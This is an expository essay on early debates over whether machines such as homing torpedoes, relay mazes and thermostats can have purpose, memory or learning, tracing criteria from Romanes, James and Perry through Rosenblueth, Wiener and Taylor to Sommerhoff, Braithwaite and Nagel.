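# Purpose, Memory and Learning in Machines: The Criteria and the Test Cases

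## What was claimed, and how purpose, memory and learning were judged in animals

Purpose, memory and learning are words from the study of living things, but between 1943 and the early 1950s a handful of engineers, physiologists and mathematicians began to apply them literally to machines. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow defined purpose so that a target-seeking torpedo could have one. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled robots with two valves each (vacuum tubes that amplify or switch an electric current), and later a circuit that he said learned by association. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, built a maze machine that used telephone relays to store what it had found.

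None of these machines did very much. They matter because they started an argument over what would show that a machine has a purpose, remembers something or has learned. The builders could draw on sixty years of debate among psychologists about the same questions in animals, with oysters, caterpillars and dogs as the test cases.

### Feedback, relays, reflexes and behaviourism

In negative feedback, a device measures how far it is from a set condition and uses the measurement to reduce the distance. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with its setting, turns the furnace on if the room is too cold, and turns it off when the room reaches the setting. A heater on a timer cannot do this because it does not measure the room's temperature. Engineers use the word servomechanism for a machine that controls itself by negative feedback. The governor of a steam engine is an older device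 that works on the same principle. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outward and close down the steam valve.

A relay is an electrically operated switch. Current in a coil turns it into a magnet, which pulls an arm that opens or closes a contact in another circuit. If the builder wires the relay so that its closed contact supplies current to the coil, the contact stays closed after the original current stops. The relay then holds one of two positions depending on what happened earlier, which is enough to store one binary digit.

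The conditioned reflex comes from Ivan Pavlov's work on dogs. Food in the mouth makes a dog salivate. If a sound accompanies the food often enough, the dog begins to salivate at the sound alone. If the sound then keeps coming without food, the response fades.

Behaviourism, which John B. Watson launched in the United States in 1913, studies what goes into an organism and what comes out, and leaves its private experience aside. Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher and student of William James, defended it in a 1921 article excerpted in Fixing Psychology's *The once and future behaviorism* (2014). He argued that psychology had dropped an old theory of the soul without losing any facts about mental life, and could do the same with the theory that introspection reveals the basic units of mind. In a later chapter, *Motor-Affective Psychology*, Perry wrote drily that behaviourists watch animals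 in cages and infants in nurseries, "no questions asked".

This doctrine was convenient for anyone building machines, because a machine has inputs and outputs but no introspections to report. If a psychologist may use only inputs and outputs to judge a rat, it is hard to see why a machine should not be judged the same way.

### Tests for animals

The oldest of the tests is for learning. George Romanes, a British naturalist and friend of Darwin's, proposed in *Animal Intelligence* (1882) that an animal shows mind if it makes new adjustments, or changes old ones, as a result of its own experience. One of his cases was the oyster. Oysters fresh from deep water open their shells in the air, lose their water and die. Oysters that have spent time in a reservoir where the water sometimes drops learn to stay shut, and survive much longer. Romanes had this case second-hand, but his argument depends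 little on it. He held that a reflex is inherited machinery, and that heredity cannot supply in advance the changes an individual will make to that machinery during its life. This step is weak because an animal can inherit a general capacity to change with experience, and an engineer can certainly build one into a machine.

Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist, wanted a criterion that relied less on the idea of mind. He used associative memory, which he defined as the mechanism by which a stimulus produces both its usual effect and the effect of another stimulus that once acted at about the same time. An animal that can learn from training has associative memory, but much behaviour that looks intelligent does not require it. Loeb studied a caterpillar that leaves its winter nest in spring and climbs to the tips of the branches, where the first leaves are opening. His experiment suggested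 that the caterpillars were following light, although they appeared to be searching for food. He put them in a glass tube with leaves at one end and the light at the other, and they crawled to the light and starved there.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James proposed a test for purpose. In the passage that *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* quotes, he took "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means" as the mark of mentality. Sticks and stones fail this test because they move only when something pushes them. James also compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings move toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly, but if a wall stands between them, he finds a way round or over it. His end is fixed, and he can change his path as much as he needs to in order to reach it. The filings'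 path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on chance.

In *Psychology*, William McDougall (1912), then teaching at Oxford, compared a billiard ball with a guinea-pig. The ball stays where the player puts it, and after a push it rolls until its momentum runs out or the cushion deflects it. The guinea-pig, set down on a lawn, runs for its hole. If someone pushes it another way, it turns back. If something blocks its path, it tries to get round or over, and it keeps trying until it arrives or has no energy left. McDougall's *An Introduction to Social Psychology* gives a numbered list of the marks of behaviour. The striving continues until it reaches its natural end. The kind and direction of movement vary for as long as an obstacle remains. The whole organism takes part, whereas a reflex involves only a part of it.

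Two of McDougall's marks recur throughout the later dispute, and this report calls them persistence and plasticity. Persistence is continuing or renewing effort toward an end after a disturbance. Plasticity is reaching the same end by different routes when conditions change.

An observer can record whether an animal persists and varies its route, but McDougall took these behaviors as signs of something the observer does not record. He thought people understand the guinea-pig only by analogy with their own experience of effort, and that no mechanical explanation of such facts had "the least plausibility". In a later chapter of *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he treated active striving toward a goal as a basic category of psychology, a type of process that nobody could resolve into mechanical sequences. If a machine persisted and varied its route, he would therefore have to concede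 either that a mechanism can strive or that his marks do not prove striving.

### Two feedback devices that failed the test

Unlike the other psychologists and philosophers of his day, Perry discussed a machine. His 1917 paper, *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, provisionally defines purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. That is, the agent acts as it does because of what it expects the action to bring about.

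Perry tested this definition against processes that only look purposive. A moving body that slows down tends toward rest, but it does not move for the sake of coming to rest. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped, and the flame did nothing to oppose it. A house with a thermostat is different because a change from the set temperature starts a mechanism whose effect cancels the disturbance. Perry granted that this is the same principle as coughing, or as breathing faster when the muscles give off too much carbon dioxide. He also called it "accidental" to the mechanism that humans had designed it, since such a device might have arisen naturally.

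Perry's formula for all such cases was E + R = C, where E is the action of the environment, R the response and C a constant result. The simplest form is compensation, in which responses of −1, −2 and −3 offset disturbances of 1, 2 and 3 and keep the sum at zero. Growth is more complex because the sum must rise through an orderly series. In Perry's illustration, the environment supplies 1 and the organism adds 1 to make 2. The environment then supplies 3 and the organism adds nothing, leaving 3. Next the environment supplies 5 and the organism subtracts 1 to make 4. The series continues to a final value, at which the job is done. Migration also fits the formula if one counts a whole series of responses together. A bird that starts south in autumn is not yet cold, but the complete flight offsets the effect of the winter.

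Perry classed all of it as automatic. The environment varies independently, the response follows from it by a constant rule, and the constant result is just a description of that rule. A response can be said to occur because of its result only if the result itself determines whether the response occurs. A dog that stops coming to its owner once coming no longer brings a walk seems to meet this condition, but a thermostat does not. Perry allowed that it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature "good" for the heating plant, but he thought it more convenient to keep the language of purpose for adjustment that is plastic or modifiable.

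This objection is better than most that machine builders later had to answer, because it doesn't appeal to consciousness or living matter, and an engineer can learn from it what is missing.

Much later Perry, in *The Object of Interest*, explained what "expectation" means. Someone can expect a clap of thunder that never comes, so an expectation has a content that does not depend on what happens next. For a related reason, he refused to identify a goal with the state in which activity stops. Lack of food makes an animal restless and food ends the restlessness, but that alone is only cause and effect. The animal must already have the goal while it is still hungry.

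In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), the philosopher C. J. Ducasse described a similar device, a water tank with a ball float. When water is drawn off, the float drops and opens the inlet, which restores the level. Ducasse saw no purpose in this automatic process. In his view, anyone who calls the restored level an "end" rather than an "effect" is only reading a personal interest into the tank.

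Ducasse required something more specific than Perry's expectation. The performer of an act must believe that it will lead to some result and must desire that result, and the belief and desire must jointly cause the act. A prospector who digs for gold therefore has a purpose, but a squirrel that stores nuts does not, because nobody supposes it believes that the nuts will save it from starving next winter. Ducasse did not restrict what belief and desire could consist of, and he accepted nerve currents, so his definition allows for a purposive mechanism. It excludes the tank because the tank has no such belief or desire.

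### Machines that learned before 1943

Machine models of learning came before machine models of purpose. In 1929 the psychologist Clark Hull and the chemist H. D. Baernstein described an electrical model of the conditioned reflex. One switch, which stood for food, lit a lamp. A second switch did nothing at first, but after an experimenter had operated the two together several times, it lit the lamp on its own. Hull and Baernstein reasoned that learning, like flight, need not be limited to living things, and that enough of these units, suitably connected, might be able to learn by trial and error.

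Hull and Baernstein's bench-top circuit fits Loeb's definition of associative memory almost word for word, since one stimulus comes to produce the effect of another that used to act alongside it. Loeb meant the definition to separate animals that learn from animals that only react.

In 1933 *Scientific American* presented Thomas Ross's machine under the title "Machines That Think". The machine ran a feeler along the slots of a comb-shaped maze. On its first run the feeler went into the blind slots. A mechanical memory recorded these failures, and on a later run the feeler skipped those slots. Ross thought scientists could build such machines on the principles that a psychological theory assumes, then compare the machines' behaviour with an animal's.

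Ross's machine passes Romanes's test as worded, because it changed what it did as a result of its own experience. Few people would conclude that it had a mind, so the result gives more reason to doubt the test than to credit the machine with one. Ross had decided beforehand what experience could change and how, and Romanes thought heredity could not make that kind of provision in advance.

### Three kinds of criterion, and one dog

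Some of these tests disagree because they test different things. A behavioural criterion depends only on what a system does in response to its surroundings. James's and McDougall's marks are behavioural in practice, whatever the two men took them to be signs of. A mechanism criterion depends on the internal parts and causes that produce the behaviour. Ducasse's belief and desire are of this kind, as is Perry's expectation. An origin criterion depends on how the system came to have the behaviour, for instance by design, by selection or by its own experience. Romanes's test is largely of this kind, so nobody can apply it by watching a single performance. Loeb's test is a mixture, since he defined associative memory as a mechanism and tested for it by training.

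A dog comes when its owner whistles from the other side of a hedge. The gate is shut, so the dog runs along the hedge until it finds a gap. The next day the owner has blocked the gap, and the dog gets through somewhere else. This meets the behavioural criterion for purpose because the end is fixed and the means vary.

Suppose a physiologist could trace everything that happens in the dog's brain, and found that the whistle triggers running toward the sound and an obstacle triggers turning, through connections built up by many pairings of whistle and food. Suppose also that nothing in the brain amounts to a belief about what will happen when the dog arrives. Ducasse would then have to say that the dog had no purpose in coming, even though its movements are the same as before.

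Whether the dog learned to come to the whistle depends on its history. If its owner fed it at the whistle when it was a puppy, it learned to come, and this counts as learning under Romanes's test. Another dog might run to a whistle the first time it heard one, because a breeder had for generations kept only the dogs that did so. That dog would not have learned to come, though the two dogs would look the same on film.

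Whether origin also bears on purpose is more contested. McDougall distinguished the purposes that theologians found in nature, which came from a designer outside it, from the purposes that belong to an agent itself. Someone who applies that distinction to a whistle-following robot can say that the purpose is the builder's and the robot has none. Perry's remark about the thermostat points the other way. He warned against confusing how people came to invent a mechanism with how it works.

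## The target-seeking torpedo: purpose defined as control by feedback

The claim that a torpedo can have a purpose grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns. Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and asked for "some corner of activity" in which he could be useful (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He had several ideas, including huge balloons that would burn in the path of enemy planes, but the military was interested in his idea for a device to aim guns.

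### The anti-aircraft predictor

An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach the height at which it exploded. In that time the target could travel two miles, according to Malapi-Nelson (2015) in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, so the gun had to point at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Gun crews already had early computers, called predictors, that calculated where to aim from soldiers' estimates of the target's size, speed and height and of the wind. The guns did reasonably well against bombers, which flew slowly and fairly straight, but much worse against fighters.

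Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explained why he thought anyone could predict the path of a dodging plane. A straight line is a good first guess, because a plane that weaves takes longer to finish its mission and stays in danger longer. The pilot will probably start to dodge once the first shell bursts, but too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane. The controls also take time to work, because moving a control surface changes the plane's acceleration, which must then change its velocity and finally its position. A pilot under fire is also likely to fall back on manoeuvres from his training. Wiener thus imagined a pilot with few choices, and Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, remark that the project's success depended partly on the type of enemy he imagined.

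If so, the plane's recent path carries information about its next few seconds. Wiener looked for a mathematical operation on the past path that would give the best estimate of the future position, which in the simplest case means the estimate with the smallest average squared error. No machine can carry out the ideal operation, but engineers can build approximations, and Wiener tried some of them on the differential analyser, Bush's computer for solving differential equations. He then worked on the theory and the apparatus with Julian Bigelow, an engineer. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success".

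The work led Wiener and Bigelow to think about the gunners. In most systems a person still pointed the gun, so the designers needed to describe him in the same mathematical terms as the rest of the system. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that feedback is extremely important in voluntary action. Someone who picks up a pencil does not choose which muscles to contract, and most people could not name them. They decide to pick it up, and the movement then reduces the remaining distance moment by moment. The nervous system needs continuous information about that distance, from the eyes or from the sense of where the limbs are. Syphilis of the nervous system can destroy the sense of limb position, and a patient who has lost it cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or something else takes its place.

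Engineers knew that too much feedback can do as much harm as too little. If a ship's steering gear reacts too violently, the rudder swings past the right position, then too far the other way, and goes on until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether any illness made patients overshoot like this when they tried to do something deliberately. Rosenblueth answered at once that purpose tremor did, and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The three then wrote a paper together.

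### The classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object, living or not, without considering its internal workings. They looked only at its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it). They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Since this covers nearly everything, they divided behaviour into narrower classes, one feature at a time.

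They first classified behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy that stays in the air around it. A torpedo is active because it carries its own means of propulsion.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. For a torpedo, that would be contact with a ship. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose in this sense. A clock is made for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition. A gun can serve somebody's purpose,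 but it fires equally well at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to what it does. The paper's example of an intrinsically purposeful machine is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines. The paper classes all other active behaviour as "random", though the word is a poor description of a clock's orderly movement.

They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses negative feedback. They called behaviour that uses it "teleological", reviving an old word for explanation by ends. A snake striking at a frog does not use feedback during the strike, because nerve impulses probably could not travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change the movement. They gave the same classification to a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp but that cannot detect light.

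Behaviour with feedback can be predictive or not. An amoeba follows a source that attracts it without anticipating where the source will move. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because smell gives it information about space but not time. A cat chasing a mouse does predict, because it runs toward where the mouse will be.

Finally, Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked prediction by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. An anti-aircraft gunner, who must predict the paths of both the plane and the shell, would need at least second-order prediction. They guessed that a rat or a dog could not manage the third or fourth order, and that this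 might be one difference between humans and other mammals.

Both predictive and non-predictive servomechanisms existed, so a torpedo could go in either class, and it is not always easy to tell which from the outside. A torpedo can intercept a moving ship by turning to keep the ship on the same compass bearing while the range closes. An observer would see it heading for the ship's future position, although nothing inside it had calculated that position. This torpedo predicts as well as the cat does if prediction is just a feature of the path, but if prediction means working out what will happen, an observer has to look inside both of them to tell whether they predict.

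### When the correction is too strong

A small calculation shows how feedback brings a torpedo onto its target, and how it can fail to. Suppose the torpedo points 20° to the right of a target that stays put. It measures this error and turns back by k times the amount, where k is a number that the designer chooses. The new error is the old one minus k times the old one:

new error = (1 − k) × old error

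Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − k, so an initial error of 20 becomes 20 × (1 − k)ⁿ after n corrections. With k = 0.5, each correction halves the error, which runs 20, 10, 5, 2.5. With k = 1, one correction removes the error. With k = 1.5, the torpedo overshoots to the left, but by less than it was off before, and the error runs 20, −10, 5, −2.5. With k = 2, the error alternates between 20 and −20 for ever. With k = 2.2, the error grows with each correction, running 20, −24, 28.8, −34.56. The error shrinks towards zero only if k is between 0 and 2.

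In the case of k = 2.2, every single turn is in the right direction. The torpedo misses because each turn is too big.

Delay makes the overshoot worse. Suppose that each turn responds to the error one step earlier, and that the error had already been 20° for a while at the start. Without the delay, k = 1.2 would be harmless, giving errors of 20, −4 and 0.8. With the delay, the first turn still takes the error from 20 to −4. But the second turn responds to the old 20° on the right, although the torpedo now points slightly to the left, and pushes the error out to −28. The series continues −23.2, 10.4, 38.2, with ever wider swings. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant this when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies, because the correction arrives so late that it adds to the error.

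They compared this with a patient with cerebellar damage. At rest he shows no obvious trouble. If a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

This analogy is stronger evidence than most analogies between machines and brains, because Wiener and Bigelow described the symptom before they knew that any patient had it. The evidence is still limited. A growing oscillation shows that some loop is unstable, but not whether the cause is too strong a correction or too long a delay, or what a healthy cerebellum does to prevent it. The suggestion also concerns the internal organisation of the nervous system, which their method was meant to leave out.

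The patient also shows that an object can be goal-directed without reaching its goal, since he has a purpose and does not achieve it. A torpedo with k = 2.2 should then count as seeking its target. But someone who saw only its track, which swings further off at every turn, might well conclude that it was avoiding the target or had no goal at all. To find out, the observer would have to run an experiment, such as moving the target and noting which way the torpedo turns, though this would still be a behavioural test.

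The calculation also makes teleology less mysterious, because each of the torpedo's turns depends only on a present or past error. Scientists had come to distrust teleology because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one, as if the collision steered the torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that teleology is compatible with determinism and that purpose can be studied without final causes. Both conclusions are right, and none of the later objections undermines them.

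### Interpretation, fact and the class without feedback

The words "may be interpreted" are a weak point in the definition, since almost anything can be interpreted as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed this. They argued that a man who decides to lift a glass selects a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions, and that this purpose is "a physiological fact" rather than an arbitrary interpretation. As support, they pointed out that physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary movement. Stimulating the motor regions of the brain does not duplicate a voluntary act, and they thought this was because it sets off the output without setting off a purpose. But the failure could have many other causes. Stimulation with an electrode is crude, for example, and might fail to duplicate a voluntary act even if there were no separate purpose to set off.

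The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because an observer can use interpretation to find out about a fact. But if the man's purpose is physiological, it is inside him, and the torpedo's purpose should then be something inside the torpedo, presumably the part that compares its heading with the direction of the target. They did not locate purpose there, as that would have turned their behavioural criterion into a criterion about mechanism. Instead, they granted that their definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", and kept the concept because it was useful.

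"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" has a similar problem with feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, yet the same paragraph describes purposeful behaviour without it. It explains that some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". The snake sees the frog, aims and then strikes blind, so the signals come before the movement and not during it. This explanation covers the snake, but a single look beforehand is hardly control by a continuing margin of error.

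This definition does not explain how a machine that cannot detect light could have the purpose of hitting a lamp. The machine receives no signal from the lamp, because a person did the looking and the aiming. It is hard to see how it differs from the gun, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says has no purpose of its own. Either both should count as purposeful or neither should. Excluding both is clearly better, since otherwise a well-aimed brick with a motor would have a purpose.

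Dropping the class of purposeful behaviour without feedback would leave a snake's strike without a purpose, which sounds odd. But a snake that misses can strike again, and a longer film of the hunt would show feedback from one strike to the next. Whether behaviour uses feedback therefore depends partly on where the observer starts and stops the film, and the classification gives no rule for choosing those points.

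It also leaves out the past, since every division concerns what an object does in a single episode and not whether it does better the next time. A torpedo that made the same mistakes on every run would count as just as purposeful as one that improved. This is a real disagreement with Perry, who had kept the language of purpose for adjustment that can itself change.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that an engineer of the day could use metal and vacuum tubes to build a robot that behaved roughly like an animal. The robot could easily be faster and stronger than the animal, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". They were estimating what engineers could do in 1943, without claiming that machines were incapable of more, and they said that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms had appeared so far. Wiener gave learning a much larger place in his 1961 preface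 to the second edition of *Cybernetics*. He wrote that the idea of a learning machine was as old as cybernetics, because the anti-aircraft predictor depended on statistics from many earlier flight paths. Engineers could work out these statistics in advance, but a machine could also gather them from its own observations and adjust its predictions to fit. Only a machine that gathered its own statistics would meet the old test of change through experience.

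### Taylor's attack and the reply

*Cybernetics* drew attention to the earlier paper, and *Philosophy of Science* published a debate about it in its October 1950 issue. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, and Taylor answered their reply.

Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a static object behaves whenever the things around it move. He was right, and the definition needs tightening. The problem is minor, though, because a rock among blowing leaves supplies no energy, so the first division excludes it as passive.

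Taylor's complaint about "correlation" is more serious. Under the 1943 definition, an object has reached its goal when it stands in a definite correlation with something else, but "correlation" is left undefined. Taylor assumed the ordinary meaning, that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, every process that stops anywhere has reached a goal. For example, a car that breaks down on a hill is in a definite spatial relation to the nearest church. The car is active, since it has an engine, so the first division does not exclude it.

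Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the dispute, discusses a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. Eleven o'clock was clearly not the goal of its movement, because the position in which it stopped does not explain how it moved before. This is a good reason to exclude the clock, but the argument depends on feedback. The target's position helps to explain the torpedo's course because the torpedo responds to it all the way. Taylor's objection therefore defeats the broad definition of purposeful behaviour but not the narrower definition of teleological behaviour.

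In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to most of their paper. They also said his criticisms were weaker because he had not offered his own account of purpose.

Their best argument in the reply is a thought experiment, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Does it make any important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the car is driven by a human being or by suitable mechanical sense organs and controls?

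On an open road, a car steered by a driver chasing a man and a car steered by a mechanism that only turns toward him behave alike. When the man swerves, the car swerves after him. If he runs behind a wall, the driver goes round it, but the mechanism drives into the wall and stays there, like William James's iron filings pressed against a card. A simple target-seeking torpedo would do the same at a breakwater. It has persistence, because it returns to its course after a disturbance. Its plasticity is slight, because it can reach the target from many starting positions but cannot make a detour. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that an engineer should build a better mechanism. In principle this is a fair answer, but it means that the likeness between driver and machine holds only for the conditions in which somebody has tested it.

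The example also assumes what was in dispute, because its first sentence says that the car has the purpose of running the man down. Taylor had asked how anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A bodyguard's car also follows a man, but an observer could tell the two cars apart by seeing what happens when the man stops, so behaviour does settle some questions about purpose. It would be much harder to tell whether the goal was the man, his coat or the sound of his footsteps, and testing each possibility would take a separate experiment.

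Rózsahegyi reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in their reply, took the goal of an acoustically guided torpedo to be the source of the sound and considered human purposes irrelevant. Similarly, the goal of a light-sensitive machine is the light, which it may seek or avoid.

Rózsahegyi saw a difficulty with this last remark. Two machines may receive the same signals from the same lamp, yet one goes toward it while the other goes away. Since the lamp is the same for both, it cannot be the whole goal. The goal must be a relation between machine and lamp, and how the machine is built determines that relation. She went on to argue that because human beings build the machine, no one can explain its goal without referring to the builders' goals.

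She allowed that human purposes do not explain the difference between a torpedo and an ordinary gun, since both serve them and only the torpedo changes course when the target appears. Her further argument, about who built the machine, rests on an origin criterion, which explains how the wiring came to be there. Once the wiring is there, the torpedo would turn toward the sound whether an engineer had designed it or it had come about by nature, a point Perry made about the thermostat. Taylor's objection therefore holds in a limited form. Showing that a torpedo steers by feedback does not require any reference to human purposes, but it is very easy to bring them in when describing what it is steering for.

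### Taylor's rejoinder and the missing ship

Taylor admitted in his rejoinder that the reply had removed some difficulties, and that he should have said what he thought purpose was. He now defined it in terms of belief and desire, and acknowledged that Ducasse's 1926 paper had suggested this analysis. He meant belief in a broad sense. If a man sits down and the chair collapses, one can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair. Taylor treated desire in the same way. He also pointed out that a person does not have to infer what he is trying to do from watching his own behaviour.

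Taylor needed the broad sense of belief because people do many purposeful things without thinking about them. But if an unconsidered readiness to sit counts as a belief about the chair, it isn't obvious why a torpedo's readiness to turn left shouldn't count as a belief about the ship. He would have to add another condition to exclude the torpedo, such as having a mind or being able to draw inferences. Belief and desire give a reasonable mechanism criterion for purpose, but they do not by themselves show that machines fail it.

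Moulyn (1951), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, wrote to the same journal that the discussion had overlooked the psychological side of the problem. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Taylor, whose account consisted of two psychological states, but it applies well enough to Rosenblueth and Wiener.

Taylor also charged that the thesis was old. He wrote that Perry had reviewed virtually the same one in 1917 and had used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. He added that Stevenson Smith had described many such cases in 1914 and had called them auto-adjustment, without mentioning purpose.

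The charge is largely fair. *The Engineering of Purpose* credits the 1943 paper with the first clear link between the behaviour of living things and that of engineered feedback systems, but Perry had already likened the thermostat to the body's automatic responses. But he reviewed the thesis to reject it. He also had no account of what happens when a correction is too large or too late, so his formula could not have led anyone to ask about a tremor. The question about tremor was new, and so was the treatment of the error as a signal that a designer can measure and tune.

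The most damaging objection to the definition is that it uses "goal" for two different things. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the goal as a final condition, but they also say that signals from the goal direct the behaviour. As Rózsahegyi reports, the philosopher Israel Scheffler noticed that the final condition cannot be the source of the signals. The final condition is the torpedo's collision with the ship, which has not happened yet and so sends out no signals. The sound comes from the ship. The account is consistent only if the goal is the ship or, as in the 1950 reply, the source of the sound.

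But if purpose requires signals from the goal, the goal has to exist. A man can spend an hour searching his house for keys that he dropped in the street. His purpose is to find the keys, yet no signals from them reach him because they are not there. This is the missing-goal problem, and it also arises for machines. Suppose a ship's crew throws a noise-making decoy overboard, and the torpedo turns and hits it. If the goal was the source of the sound, the torpedo has succeeded. The people who launched it will say that it missed, but Rosenblueth and Wiener had ruled the launchers' purpose irrelevant. Their account therefore allows a torpedo to miss its goal, but not to pursue the wrong one.

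Taylor's account can explain the case of the man and his keys. The man desires the keys and falsely believes that they are in the house, and a belief can be about something that isn't there. Perry's expectation can be too. To apply it to the torpedo, someone would have to find a state of the mechanism that is about ships and can be mistaken about them. A part that compares the loudness of sound on two sides does not seem to be such a state. Some later writers tried to keep feedback and change the definition of a goal instead.

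## The thermostat: later definitions of a goal and their counterexamples

A room thermostat is a good test of these later definitions because it does so little. It doesn't chase anything or choose a path, and anyone who takes off the cover can see how it works. It should therefore be possible to say exactly what its goal is or, if it has none, what is missing.

### Three disturbances

The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as its temperature changes. When the strip is cool enough, its free end touches a contact, which completes a circuit and turns on the furnace. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy described a thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below the set temperature, turns it off one degree above, and leaves it unchanged in between. With the dial at 20 °C, the furnace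 starts at 19 °C and stops at 21 °C.

Suppose it is 0 °C outside. At around 20 °C the room loses 2 degrees an hour, and the furnace adds 6 when it runs. The room takes an hour to cool from 21 to 19 and half an hour to climb back, so the furnace runs a third of the time. Someone then opens the window a little, which doubles the loss to 4 degrees an hour. The room cools in half an hour and takes an hour to recover, so the furnace runs two-thirds of the time, but the temperature stays in the same range. If someone opens the window wide and the loss rises to 7 degrees an hour, the furnace runs continuously, but the room still cools to about 17 °C and stays there.

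If the furnace fails, the strip closes the circuit at 19 and keeps it closed while the room cools towards freezing.

The last disturbance is a lamp close enough to the thermostat to keep the strip 5 degrees warmer than the room. The furnace now starts when the room falls to 14 degrees and stops when it reaches 16. The strip still stays between 19 and 21.

### Sommerhoff and Braithwaite

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff looked for an account of goals that would cover people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, counts him with the 1943 paper on the cybernetic side of the debate, but Sommerhoff's definition does not mention signals from a goal. His "directive correlation" relates a response to a circumstance and to a later result. An earlier event must affect both the response and the circumstance.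 As that event varies over some range, the two must change together so that the result follows each time. When the two are mismatched, the result must not follow.

In the heated room, the earlier event is the opening of the window, the circumstance is the heat loss over the next few hours, the response is the heat from the furnace, and the result is a room within 1 degree of 20. With the window shut, the room loses 2 degrees an hour and the furnace supplies 2 on average. With the window ajar, both rates are 4. If the room lost 4 and the furnace still supplied 2, the room would soon be too cold. So the furnace's response is directively correlated with the heat loss, up to a loss of about 6 degrees an hour.

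Sommerhoff's definition is close to Perry's formula of 1917, in which environment and response add up to a constant. Sommerhoff added the common cause and the requirement about what would have happened in other circumstances. These additions do not meet Perry's objection that all such cases are automatic, since a perfectly automatic response can satisfy the definition.

When the furnace has failed, it produces no heat however much the room loses, so the correlation is gone and the system no longer has 20 °C as its goal. With the lamp in place, the furnace's output still matches the heat loss, but the result that stays constant is a strip at about 20 °C and a room at about 15 °C.

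R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, gave a simpler definition in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He defined the variancy of a system in a given internal state as the set of all outside conditions under which its behaviour would lead to the goal. He called the behaviour plastic, and therefore goal-directed, if this set has more than one member. The thermostat easily qualifies, because the room reaches 20 degrees with the window shut, ajar, or a little further open.

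Plasticity in this sense requires different circumstances but not different routes. Tugby (2024) notes in *Teleology* that by different starting positions Braithwaite meant different environmental conditions, not just different places in one environment. The distinction between circumstances and routes matters for the thermostat, which copes with many conditions by a single route. It can only run the furnace for longer or shorter periods.

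### Nagel's system and the marble in the bowl

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) defines goal-directedness in terms of a system's parts. As Tugby sets out the definition, the system starts in its goal state, G, and the states of its parts together make up the state of the system. A "primary variation" is a change in one part's state that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed if, after such a change, the other parts change so that the system is later in G or on its way there. Nagel could extend this to changes outside the system by adding a variable for the environment.

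The open window is a change of this kind. If the furnace went on running for only a third of the time, the room would leave the range from 19 to 21. Instead, the strip stays cool for longer, which keeps the contact closed and the furnace running long enough to replace the lost heat. The more such changes a system can compensate for, the more strongly goal-directed it is, so goal-directedness comes in degrees. The thermostat can compensate for few changes, and only in one direction, because on a hot day it can turn the furnace off but cannot cool the room.

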